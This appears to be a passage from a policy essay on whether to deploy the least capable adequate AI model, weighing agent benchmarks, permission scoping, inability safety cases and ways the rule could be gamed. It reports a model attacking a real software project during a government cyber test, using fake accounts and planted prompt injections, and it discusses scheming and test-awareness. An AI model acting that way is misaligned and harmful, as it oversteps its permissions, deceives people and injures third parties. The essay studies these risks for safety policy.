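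Sometimes the cheapest adequate model is a large one. A provider that serves one general model to thousands of customers can keep its chips busy, while a company that runs its own small model pays for chips that often sit idle and for engineers to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues expect small models to be cheaper but concede that this is unsettled. When a large model is cheaper, a company that cares only about cost will deploy more capability than the task needs.

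Choosing a model by cost can also favour a dangerous small model. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine one that is right 99% of the time but makes all its mistakes on one subject, the interactions between particular medicines. A router set to keep 99% of the frontier model's quality at the lowest price would send every question to the small model, which would get all the questions about those interactions wrong. An explicit rule to send such questions to the frontier model would prevent this.

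### Agents that do worse than nothing

The clearest evidence that a weak model can do damage comes from *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build systems for customers. It adapts 20 real projects from 18 sectors into 95 tasks, each with a simulated company, a working system that needs improving, and staff the agent can question.

In one task, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box, but the company is losing money because a script wrongly attributes downtime to a contractor. As a result, at least one line of the monthly claim is disputed, and the contractor's credit for that month is suspended. An agent that builds only the email and chat box will not recover any of this money. To recover it, the agent has to find the faulty script, learn which contract rule applies and get approval to change the script.

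When the agent finishes, its system goes live without any further changes, and the researchers measure the result on data the agent hasn't seen. They compare the customer's own business measure, such as money saved or hours correctly charged, with what it would have been under the old system and under a solution written by experts:

$$U = \frac{\text{delivered} - \text{old system}}{\text{expert solution} - \text{old system}}.$$

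A value of 1 means the agent matches the experts, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the customer is worse off. The final score is $U$ minus $C$, a deduction for the staff time the agent took up with questions, trial runs and waiting. If the agent causes an incident such as an unauthorised action, any positive $U$ becomes zero.

Here are the results for eight of the 13 configurations, averaged over all 95 tasks:

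| Model | Improvement ($U$) | Staff time ($C$) | Score | Tasks below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.31 | 0.01 | −0.32 | 57 |
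| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.33 | 79 |

The weakest configurations scored below zero on 60% to 83% of tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that a buyer should expect a weak agent to make things worse, so it "is not a cheaper version of a strong one".

An agent can score below zero without leaving customers worse off. GPT-6 Luna's systems left customers no better or worse off on average, and its negative score comes entirely from the staff time it wasted. Mistral Small 4, by contrast, asked only about 0.7 questions per task, and the systems it delivered were worse than the old ones on 51 tasks even before staff time was deducted. On 23 tasks they did more harm than the expert solution did good. The averages understate this harm because the researchers counted any $U$ below −1 as −1.

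Much of the damage happened because nobody had told the agent certain facts. On 20 of the tasks, the researchers also tried instructions that spelled out the problem, the rules and the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.11 with these instructions, compared with −0.25 when it had only the customer's original request. GLM-5.3 Flash's gap behind Claude Opus 5.5 shrank from 0.31 to 0.14. This fits the argument of Belcak and colleagues that cheaper models do well on carefully defined work, but it also shows that they can do much worse when the work is poorly defined. Extended thinking did not help Haiku, the weakest model, which scored −0.35 with it switched on.

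These results reflect capability more than size. GPT-5.5 is not a small model, yet it scored below zero on 44 tasks. Haiku 4.5 is a generation older than the Claude models at the top of the table, so its deficit reflects age as well as size. Stronger models did not always cost more to run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.37 at about $0.24 per run, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.19 at $1.54. Nobody had fine-tuned the small models for the work, although a fair search for a simpler model would require it.

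A properly run sufficiency rule would reject all the models at the bottom of the table, because they would miss any sensible performance bar. But a bar that counts only successes can favor a more harmful model. Suppose a success scores 1 and no change scores 0. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and changes nothing on the rest averages 0.70. A model that succeeds on 75% but does damage scored at −0.8 on each of the rest averages 0.55, despite its higher success rate. Testers should therefore give damage a negative score. They should also include the customer's existing system among the alternatives, since the simplest option is to deploy no model.

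### Harm by competence

Most of the damage in FDE-Gym happens when a model tries to do its job and gets it wrong. A model can also do harm by succeeding at something harmful, such as helping a criminal or taking an unauthorised step to help finish its task. FDE-Gym penalises this second kind of harm lightly, since an agent that takes an unauthorised action loses its gains but nothing more.

In July 2026 a very capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, did something of this sort to real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had asked it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The model had internet access and instead attacked a real open-source project, to get the target to install the corrupted code. It submitted a malicious change, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and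 planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI assistants. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, with the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models switched off.

A weak model could not have done most of this. To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

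| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some of these figures support the argument that less capable models are safer. The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked the ability to carry out an attack.

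The newer Claude models don't fit the pattern. Opus 5.5 never attempted a delivery, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had made these models better behaved or whether they were better at noticing a test. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The Astra result is also doubtful, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the reverse of AISI's ordering.

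AISI's replays of the original incident show why testers can't settle the matter by questioning a model. The researchers edited Mythos 5's progress notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. With enough edits, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked anyway in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

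Three models appear in both FDE-Gym and AISI's simulations:

| Model | FDE-Gym tasks below zero | Attempted attacks in AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 95 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 95 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 95 | 0% |

A company choosing between the two OpenAI models would trade one kind of harm for the other. If Opus 5.5 behaves outside tests as it did in them, it is safer than Astra on both kinds of harm and safer than GPT-5.5 on one. No ranking of the models by capability would predict this pattern. AISI tested no small models, so its results are not direct evidence of how often small models would attempt an attack.

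The simulations also expose a weakness of cascades, which use the capable model only for tasks that another model has just failed. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks. A cascade that escalates 10% of requests may therefore prevent much less than 90% of the capable model's misbehaviour.

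### Attacks from outside

Harm can also start with an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to trick other people's assistants. The expected damage depends on how often the agent obeys such instructions and what it can do when it obeys. A less capable agent may struggle with an elaborate plan, but many damaging instructions are simple. Almost any agent with access to an inbox can forward the last ten emails to a stranger, so using a smaller model offers little protection unless that model is also less likely to obey.

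Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that Astra is substantially more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules. That claim compares two generations of large model, and it concerns jailbreaks, which come from the user, rather than injections, which come from a third party. Testers would therefore need to try the same injections on every candidate, with the tools it will have in use. In a cascade, they should also test the rule that decides when to escalate. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that attackers can target the signals a router relies on, and someone who learns what triggers an escalation could choose which model to attack.

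### Adding up the harm

The expected harm from using model $m$ for one task is

$$H(m) = p_{\text{inc}}\, s_{\text{inc}} + p_{\text{com}}\, s_{\text{com}},$$

where $p_{\text{inc}}$ is the chance of harm by incompetence, $s_{\text{inc}}$ is how severe that harm is on average, and $p_{\text{com}}$ and $s_{\text{com}}$ are the same for harm by competence. A smaller model usually has a higher $p_{\text{inc}}$ and, if the damage argument is right, a lower $p_{\text{com}}$.

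Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A small model makes a harmful mistake in 2% of cases and a frontier model in 0.5%, and each mistake costs $50. The chance of harm by competence is one in a million for the small model and one in 100,000 for the frontier model. Such harm would cost $50,000 if the agent can reach only the refund system, and $500,000 if it can reach all the shop's systems.

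| Expected harm per case | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund system only | $1.00 + $0.05 = $1.05 | $0.25 + $0.50 = $0.75 |
| All company systems | $1.00 + $0.50 = $1.50 | $0.25 + $5.00 = $5.25 |

The small model is safer than the frontier model if the agent has broad access, but less safe if access is narrow. With these probabilities, the small model is safer if harm by competence would cost more than about $83,000. A sufficiency rule that always favours the smaller model would therefore make the shop less safe when the shop limits the agent to refunds, provided the small model's extra mistakes fall within the rule's margin.

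The prescription checker described earlier is a clearer case for the capable model. The checker can only approve or reject prescriptions, so a capable model has few ways to use its extra ability to do harm, while a small model's extra mistakes can kill people. An agent that maintains a power company's computers is closer to being a case for the small model, provided the small model's mistakes are easy to reverse.

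Testers can measure $p_{\text{inc}}$ with a few thousand tasks, but $p_{\text{com}}$ is usually far too small for that. They can't use AISI's rates, because those come from exercises built to resemble the incident, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. They can still calculate how large $p_{\text{com}}$ would have to be to change the decision. In the shop with broad access, the small model is safer if the frontier model's rate exceeds the small model's by more than 1.5 in a million. Testers would need about two million runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the frontier model's rate is below that figure.

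## How the rule fits with restricting and scoping capable agents

In the refund example, the small model was safer when the agent could reach all the shop's systems, but the frontier model was safer when the agent could reach only refunds. A company can therefore change how dangerous a capable agent is without changing its model. The capability version of a sufficiency rule governs only the choice of model, so it would have to work alongside other limits on what an AI system can do.

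### Five ways to limit an AI system

An agent can deliberately do only what its model is able to do and its tools and permissions allow. Developers and companies can therefore make it safer by limiting the model's abilities or by restricting its tools and permissions.

Choosing a less capable model shrinks $A$ broadly, including some abilities that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't change $P$. A small model with permission to delete a database can still delete it, and may be more likely to do so by mistake. Deletion takes little skill or time. An agent wiped one startup's database in nine seconds, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

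Developers can also try to remove particular abilities in training. They can filter the data, for example by leaving out texts about dangerous viruses, so that the model never learns the subject. Or they can train a finished model until it loses an ability, which researchers call unlearning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, says that removing a dangerous ability entirely would be ideal, but that this has proved technically elusive and may damage too many useful applications. For example, a model that cannot find a security flaw cannot help anyone fix it. ITPro notes that Anthropic has experimented with selectively reducing the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7. Even successful removal leaves the model's general abilities in place, and an agent with web access may be able to look up what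 its training left out.

Blocking an ability at the time of use is easier. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests or answers. The ability is still in the model, so anyone who finds a working jailbreak or steals the weights can recover it. Classifiers also screen for particular subjects, so they do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files during ordinary office work.

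A developer can instead restrict who gets access, for example by offering a model only to vetted security firms. This keeps out many criminals but doesn't limit what the model does for approved users. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while working for the UK AI Security Institute, which was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have found.

Scoping shrinks $P$ by limiting the tasks, tools, data and permissions an agent gets. The model keeps all its abilities and can use them on whatever it can still access.

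Most companies that deploy AI control only the first and last of these five methods. A hospital, for example, can choose a smaller model and give it fewer permissions, but it usually can't retrain a commercial model or decide who else may use it.

### The case for scoping

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research argue that policymakers should concentrate on scoping for now. They are concerned with AI systems that escape human control and do damage that is very costly or impossible to contain. They would prefer to act on capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do), but they don't think anyone can yet measure the relevant ones well enough.

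Researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control. They also disagree about what those abilities consist of, such as whether a system must be able to copy itself to count as surviving on its own. Nobody knows how strong each ability would have to be, and several moderate abilities might be dangerous in combination.

Stix and colleagues therefore turn to three things that people can control directly. The first is the deployment context, which includes both the setting and the use. A system that transliterates old military documents and one that helps select targets are both used in the military, but only the second is high-stakes. The second is affordances, the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. The third is permissions, which determine what the system may do with those resources. For example, an agent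 might be allowed to read a social media site but not post on it. They recommend granting only the affordances and permissions that the task strictly needs, and ruling out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

One worked example is an agent that manages someone's email. The proposed agent has access to email, the internet, a calendar and the user's files, and may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. It can answer email without the internet, because the user can supply the information it needs. It doesn't need to delete anything, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. The agent could attach a confidential file to a message, so the user might give it access to only one folder or approve each message before it goes out. A calendar that shows only free and busy times lets it arrange meetings without learning whom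 the user is seeing.

This is a sufficiency rule for permissions, and it avoids some of the worst problems of a rule for models. Nobody needs to invent a scale, because one set of permissions is narrower than another if the second contains everything in the first and more. The search is also short. The email agent's eight affordances and permissions make 256 possible combinations, but a tester can remove them one at a time and restore any that the task needs. If extra permissions never make the agent worse at its task, eight tests are enough to find a set from which no permission can be removed without the agent failing the task. The tester may still miss a narrower version of a permission, such as the single folder, if nobody thinks of it.

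The measurement problem is also less serious for a sufficiency rule than for a fixed limit on capability. A fixed limit requires someone to know how much capability is dangerous. Under a sufficiency rule, a company only has to know which of two models is less capable and whether that model can do the job. But if nobody knows which abilities lead to a loss of control, a model that ranks lower overall might still be stronger in those abilities.

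### What an agent can do within its permissions

Scoping has its own weakness because a permission covers a kind of action, and a more capable model can do more with the same permission. Suppose two agents are both allowed to email a company's suppliers and staff. A weak one might send a confusing message. A strong one trying to steal money could study how the finance director writes and persuade a clerk to change a supplier's bank details, without exceeding its permissions.

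How much a restricted agent's intelligence matters depends on what its permitted actions can lead to. A prescription checker can only approve or reject, and extra intelligence doesn't give it a third option. An agent that can write messages, run code or use the web has so many possible actions that nobody can list their consequences, so people may be able to predict very little about what will happen from its permissions alone.

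The Mythos 5 incident supports both using a less capable model and restricting access. Internet access was the only affordance the model's attack needed. A less capable model with the same access could not have carried out most of the attack, but cutting off that access would have protected the project's maintainer whichever model AISI had used.

Stix and colleagues expect scoping to become less effective. Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, so companies will have more commercial reason to widen them as models improve. A very capable system might also persuade its users to grant it more permissions, or get around the restrictions. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing permissions whenever the risks change, including when a company replaces the model with a more capable one. A company that upgrades the model behind its email agent should therefore repeat the permission tests, even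 if the agent's job is the same.

### Inability arguments

Using a less capable model also makes it easier to argue that a system is safe. Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, they argue that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Testers support this by measuring the system's dangerous abilities and showing that they fall below the level at which harm becomes plausible.

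Once a system is capable of severe harm, its developer needs something more complicated. Shah and colleagues describe three alternatives for systems that might have goals their developers did not intend:

- a supervision argument, that monitors would notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it;
- an incentives argument, that training gave the system the intended goals;
- an understanding argument, that researchers know the system's inner workings well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

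Each of these arguments has a serious gap. The monitors may be AI systems that cooperate with the one they monitor, training may not carry over to new situations, and researchers are still far from understanding models well enough to make the third argument. An inability argument avoids these gaps because it doesn't depend on the system's goals.

A simpler model also needs fewer assurances about the future. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example from 2026 of a system that is capable of serious harm but restricted from causing it. Its developer must also argue that nobody will modify the system to unlock those abilities or steal its weights. A system that could not do serious harm, however people modified or used it, would need neither assurance.

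The argument no longer holds once models become capable enough. In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought it suited the models of the time but "may stop applying soon". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Part of the case is that the agent is not good enough at scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) to deliberately sabotage a company's code. The paper predicts that any future version of the case would have to drop this part.

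Choosing a weaker model can let a developer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question, which may be the best reason for a version of the rule based on capability. This benefit appears only if the model is weak enough for the inability argument to hold. Suppose the argument holds for models that score below 50 on a test of sabotage, and three models score 40, 60 and 80. Replacing the model that scores 80 with the one that scores 60 may reduce the danger somewhat, but the company still has to rely on monitoring or on the model's goals. Using the model that scores 40 removes that need, at least for sabotage. A regulator could therefore shorten the list of models to compare by requiring developers to show that the strongest models with a valid inability argument are insufficient before they deploy a model without one.

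Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the best-known public example, Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), disputes that severe harm requires that much stealth.

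The counterexamples are accidents. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a faulty change to a powerful system, and nobody had to hide anything. The accidents show that an inability argument has to cover the model together with its permissions, because a weak model that can push updates to 8.5 million computers is dangerous regardless of its score on a test of stealth. They don't show that a model that schemes clumsily would succeed, since people look harder for sabotage once they suspect it.

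The reviewers also point out that developers are trying to build the abilities that would invalidate the argument, because customers want models that understand their situation. A company that keeps using an older, sufficient model can rely on its inability case as long as the vendor still offers the model and nobody finds a better way to elicit the model's abilities.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

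Anthropic's November 2026 releases combine several of these restrictions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 "are the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 in most applications and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. This reverses an ordinary cascade, which sends difficult requests to a stronger model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about an earlier version, says that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help. This is a modest inability argument, applied to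 one request at a time. Honest users lose some work as a result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that when Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

Anthropic also recommends a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the starting point for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, agrees that Fable won't be appreciably better for most purposes. Judging by benchmark scores, Fable's advantage depends heavily on the task. On a test of using a computer, Fable scored 89.3% and Opus 87.2%, so a rule that treated scores within three points as equivalent would block Fable for that work. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%, a gap too large for any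 reasonable margin to cover.

A sufficiency rule would turn Anthropic's advice into an obligation. Customers can currently use Fable for anything they are willing to pay for. Its safeguards cover a few dangerous subjects but don't limit its ability to work for days or direct hundreds of other agents, so a company that uses it for filing gets those abilities too. Under the rule, the company would have to show that Opus 5.5 could not do the filing.

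The rule could also cover approved users. Anthropic grants access to Mythos based on who an organisation is and what it works on. A vaccine laboratory with good reasons to use Mythos for protein design doesn't need it to write grant reports, and a sufficiency rule would require the laboratory to use Fable or Opus for those. But the rule would have to rank whole systems, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, training compute and pretraining loss, and a scale based on any of these would rank them equally.

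The rule would do less to reduce dangerous abilities than one might expect. These are Anthropic's results for the restricted models and for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards removed:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity scenarios | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

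Without safeguards, the recommended everyday model beats the previous restricted one on all three tests. A customer who moves from Fable to Opus 5.5 therefore still depends on safeguards to block the tested abilities. Which models are restricted can also change quickly. Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

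A sufficiency rule also would not replace access tiers. Criminals seeking help with a cyberattack would not comply with a requirement to prove that a smaller model was inadequate, so the developer would still have to block their requests. Anthropic could not supply the proof for a product that customers use for countless different tasks, so the duty would have to fall on the customers, who know what they want the model for.

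### Concentrating safety on the riskiest tasks

Requiring that proof for every task would take an enormous amount of work. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes a different allocation, in which companies spend heavily on safety only for the small share of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a company that pays for them will lose business to one that doesn't. Gooen replies that this assumes the company pays for them on every action. If a share $f$ of actions costs $k$ times as much as usual, the total bill rises by

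$$f(k-1).$$

Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by about 10%, but doing the same for 1% of actions nearly doubles it.

The extra money could pay for more checking while the model works, or for a different model that developers have vetted more thoroughly or built to be more transparent. A company could identify the critical tasks by studying which ones could have the worst consequences. It could also redesign its work so that fewer tasks are critical, much as firms let a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else submit requests.

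A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked whether the top tasks were those with the most risk or those given to the most capable models, since small models already get fewer controls. The reply was that tasks are ranked by their stakes, so maintaining a production database for a nuclear weapons programme would rank near the top whichever model did it. Gooen concedes that the plan fails if risk is spread widely across tasks. For example, if 1% of tasks carry 90% of the risk and the expensive safeguards remove 95% of it, total risk falls by about 86%. If those tasks carry only 30% of the risk, total risk falls by less than 29%.

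A sufficiency rule could follow the same pattern. Marking the answers for one difficult comparison took 615 hours in the example with eight candidates. A company with 200 such tasks would need 123,000 hours of marking to cover all of them, but only 1,230 for the two most dangerous.

The two approaches can still lead to different choices of model. Gooen would use the most reliable agent available for a critical task, even at 100 times the price. A sufficiency rule with a fixed bar would block that agent if a weaker model was good enough. For example, if the bar for checking prescriptions is one dangerous approval in 1,000, a small model that makes 0.9 per 1,000 would pass. The rule could then block a heavily checked frontier system that makes 0.1 per 1,000, leaving patients with nine times as many dangerous approvals. On critical tasks, the rule therefore needs either a very strict bar for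 severe errors or an exception for a more capable system shown to be safer.

Sorting tasks by their stakes also works only if agents stay within their tasks. Retrieving data from a simulated network, a task that looks harmless, became a risk to real people because Mythos 5 could leave the simulation. A company that wants to treat most of its tasks as low-risk first has to scope the agents that perform them.

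### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and is considering four ways to pay them.

The first is a program with fixed rules. It pays an invoice if the supplier, order number and amount match the company's records, and sends the rest to staff. If 7,000 invoices match each month and staff spend six minutes on each of the other 3,000, that takes them 300 hours, about two full-time jobs. This program is simpler than any language model under both versions of the rule, because a clerk can read its rules and it can do almost nothing besides pay invoices or forward them. Instructions hidden in an invoice don't affect it.

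The second design gives the 3,000 unmatched invoices to a small language model, which works out what each one is for. It can either pay an invoice or pass it to a person. It can pay only approved suppliers, using the bank account already on file, up to $5,000 per payment and $100,000 a day in total. The model can't send messages or change records.

The third uses a frontier model with the same narrow permissions. The fourth gives the frontier model broad permissions, so it can also write to suppliers and staff, browse the web, change bank details and pay any amount. This agent can settle a dispute over a missing order number on its own, but it can also empty the company's account.

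| Risk | Fixed rules | Small model, narrow permissions | Frontier model, narrow permissions | Frontier model, broad permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions send money to a stranger's account | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| The agent deceives staff or suppliers in messages | Removed | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| An approved supplier gets paid for an inflated invoice | Removed if the order is correct | Remains, up to the limits | Remains, up to the limits | Remains, with no limit |
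| A fake supplier is already on the approved list | Remains | Remains, up to the limits | Remains, up to the limits | Remains, with no limit |

Narrowing the frontier model's permissions reduces risk the most, so the company should apply a sufficiency rule to the permissions first. Staff can change bank details themselves, and the agent can pass large or disputed invoices to them. If the agent needs to check that a supplier exists, the company can let it read the official business register without giving it access to the rest of the web.

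With narrow permissions, replacing the frontier model with the small one adds much less protection. A model with only two options per invoice can't pay a stranger or talk a clerk into anything, however capable it is. Suppose the small model overpays on 1% of its 3,000 invoices and the frontier model on 0.3%, by $400 each time. The overpayments would cost the company $12,000 a month with the small model and $3,600 with the frontier model. Because the error rates differ by only 0.7 percentage points, a rule with a margin of one point would require the small model, and the company would lose $8,400 more a month for very little protection. In this design, the rule is more useful for deciding whether to use a language model at all. The fixed rules are enough for the 7,000 matching invoices, so those don't need one.

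The answer changes if the company does need the agent to negotiate with suppliers. It then has to let the agent write freely, and no list of permissions can stop the agent from lying persuasively. The rule should apply to both the permissions and the model, because a small model shown to be poor at deception would remove a risk that scoping leaves in place. The company would have to weigh that benefit against the small model's worse judgement in negotiations.

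For a public chatbot that answers chemistry questions, the rule can apply only to the model, because the chatbot has no tools to take away. The danger comes from the questions it can answer and does not refuse.

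## How the rule could be gamed

A company that wants to deploy a capable model usually makes the choices that determine whether a simpler one is judged sufficient. It defines the task, picks the measures, tunes the simpler models and runs the tests. Regulators have little experience applying such a rule to language models, so the evidence about gaming comes from scientific research, AI benchmarks and other kinds of regulation. Much of that evidence involves people who probably meant to be fair, and a company with a product to protect has more reason than they did to skew the comparison.

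### Describing the task

An applicant could game the rule by grouping easy tasks with a hard one. Suppose a hospital wants AI to book appointments, draft discharge letters and suggest diagnoses of rare diseases. A small model might manage the first two. But if the hospital applies to deploy "a general assistant for clinical staff", only a frontier model can do all three tasks, and staff will then use it for all of them. If ten of the 1,000 requests a day concern rare diseases, the frontier model will also handle the other 990, which a small model might have managed.

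Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, predict a similar tactic under the EU's AI Act. The Act has stricter requirements for AI systems used in education than for general-purpose models, so a company could present a teaching product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. They also expect some companies to add a layer of people or ordinary software, so that the product arguably no longer counts as an AI system. A lender, for example, could describe the model's output as advice and have an employee confirm every decision.

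These are mostly predictions, because the Act was too new in 2025 for there to be many documented cases. Yew and colleagues support them with precedents from other fields. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that didn't legally count as genetically modified.

A regulator could require the hospital to list its tasks separately, and allow the frontier model only for those that no simpler model can do. An auditor could later sample the request log to see what staff use the frontier model for. The hospital may have a good reason to use one model for everything, since running three can cost more and create more security problems, but it should have to state that reason and show the costs. The rule should also apply whenever a model's output influences a decision, even if a person confirms it, as the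 lender's employee does.

### Making a capable model look simple

A developer can also try to get its model ranked as simpler than it is, because the rule compares a model only with those ranked below it. This is fairly easy if the ranking is based on training compute, which hardly reflects fine-tuning or extra computation when the model is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns about distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. A developer could spend $10^{26}$ operations on a large model, distil it into a small one with $10^{24}$ more, and report only the second figure. Counting the larger model's training would help, but testing the finished system is better because it also covers fine-tuning and extra computation.

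A company could also name a small model in its application and secretly send most requests to a large one. Some sellers already do the reverse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 endpoints (connections to a particular model) at unofficial services that resell access to well-known AI models, and 11 failed an identity test. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 behaved more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Those sellers cheat to save money, while a company gaming a sufficiency rule would pay more per request to get better results. But the study shows that customers often can't tell which model is answering them.

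Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit that could detect this from the answers alone. The auditor repeatedly asks for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits, so an answer can be untypical of the model that the company named. If $a$ is the share of that model's own answers that look untypical, $q$ is the share for the hidden model, and $f$ is the share in the audit, the fraction of requests that went to the hidden model is about

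$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f - a}{q - a}.$$

Suppose 2% of the small model's answers look untypical and 62% of the large model's do. If 20% of the answers the auditor checks look untypical, the company is sending about 30% of requests to the large model.

On pairs of commercial models different enough to tell apart, the audit caught substitution at this level 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. A company that recognised the random-number requests could send only those to the small model, so auditors should also check its invoices and computing records.

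### Choosing the measure after the results

Even if a small model is as good as a frontier model, a company can find a measure on which the small model seems worse. If testers use ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing the frontier model ahead, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The company can report that measure and argue that it matters most. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the same practice in discrimination testing, where a developer reports the measures on which an algorithm looks fair and suppresses the rest.

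A developer could also game the rule by choosing which split of the data to report. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, about 20 percentage points, while the others averaged between 9 and 11. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could present logistic regression as the fairest type of model, even though it was the least fair on average.

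They call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. It can happen by accident, and the usual precaution of testing on data the model has not trained on doesn't prevent it, because the lucky result was on test data. The choice of population can mislead too. When they trained and tested models in one Boston county, a random forest looked slightly fairer than a support vector machine (another standard method), with gaps of 1.0 and 1.1 points. In a more rural area nearby, the random forest's gap was 5.9 points and the support vector machine's was 2.7.

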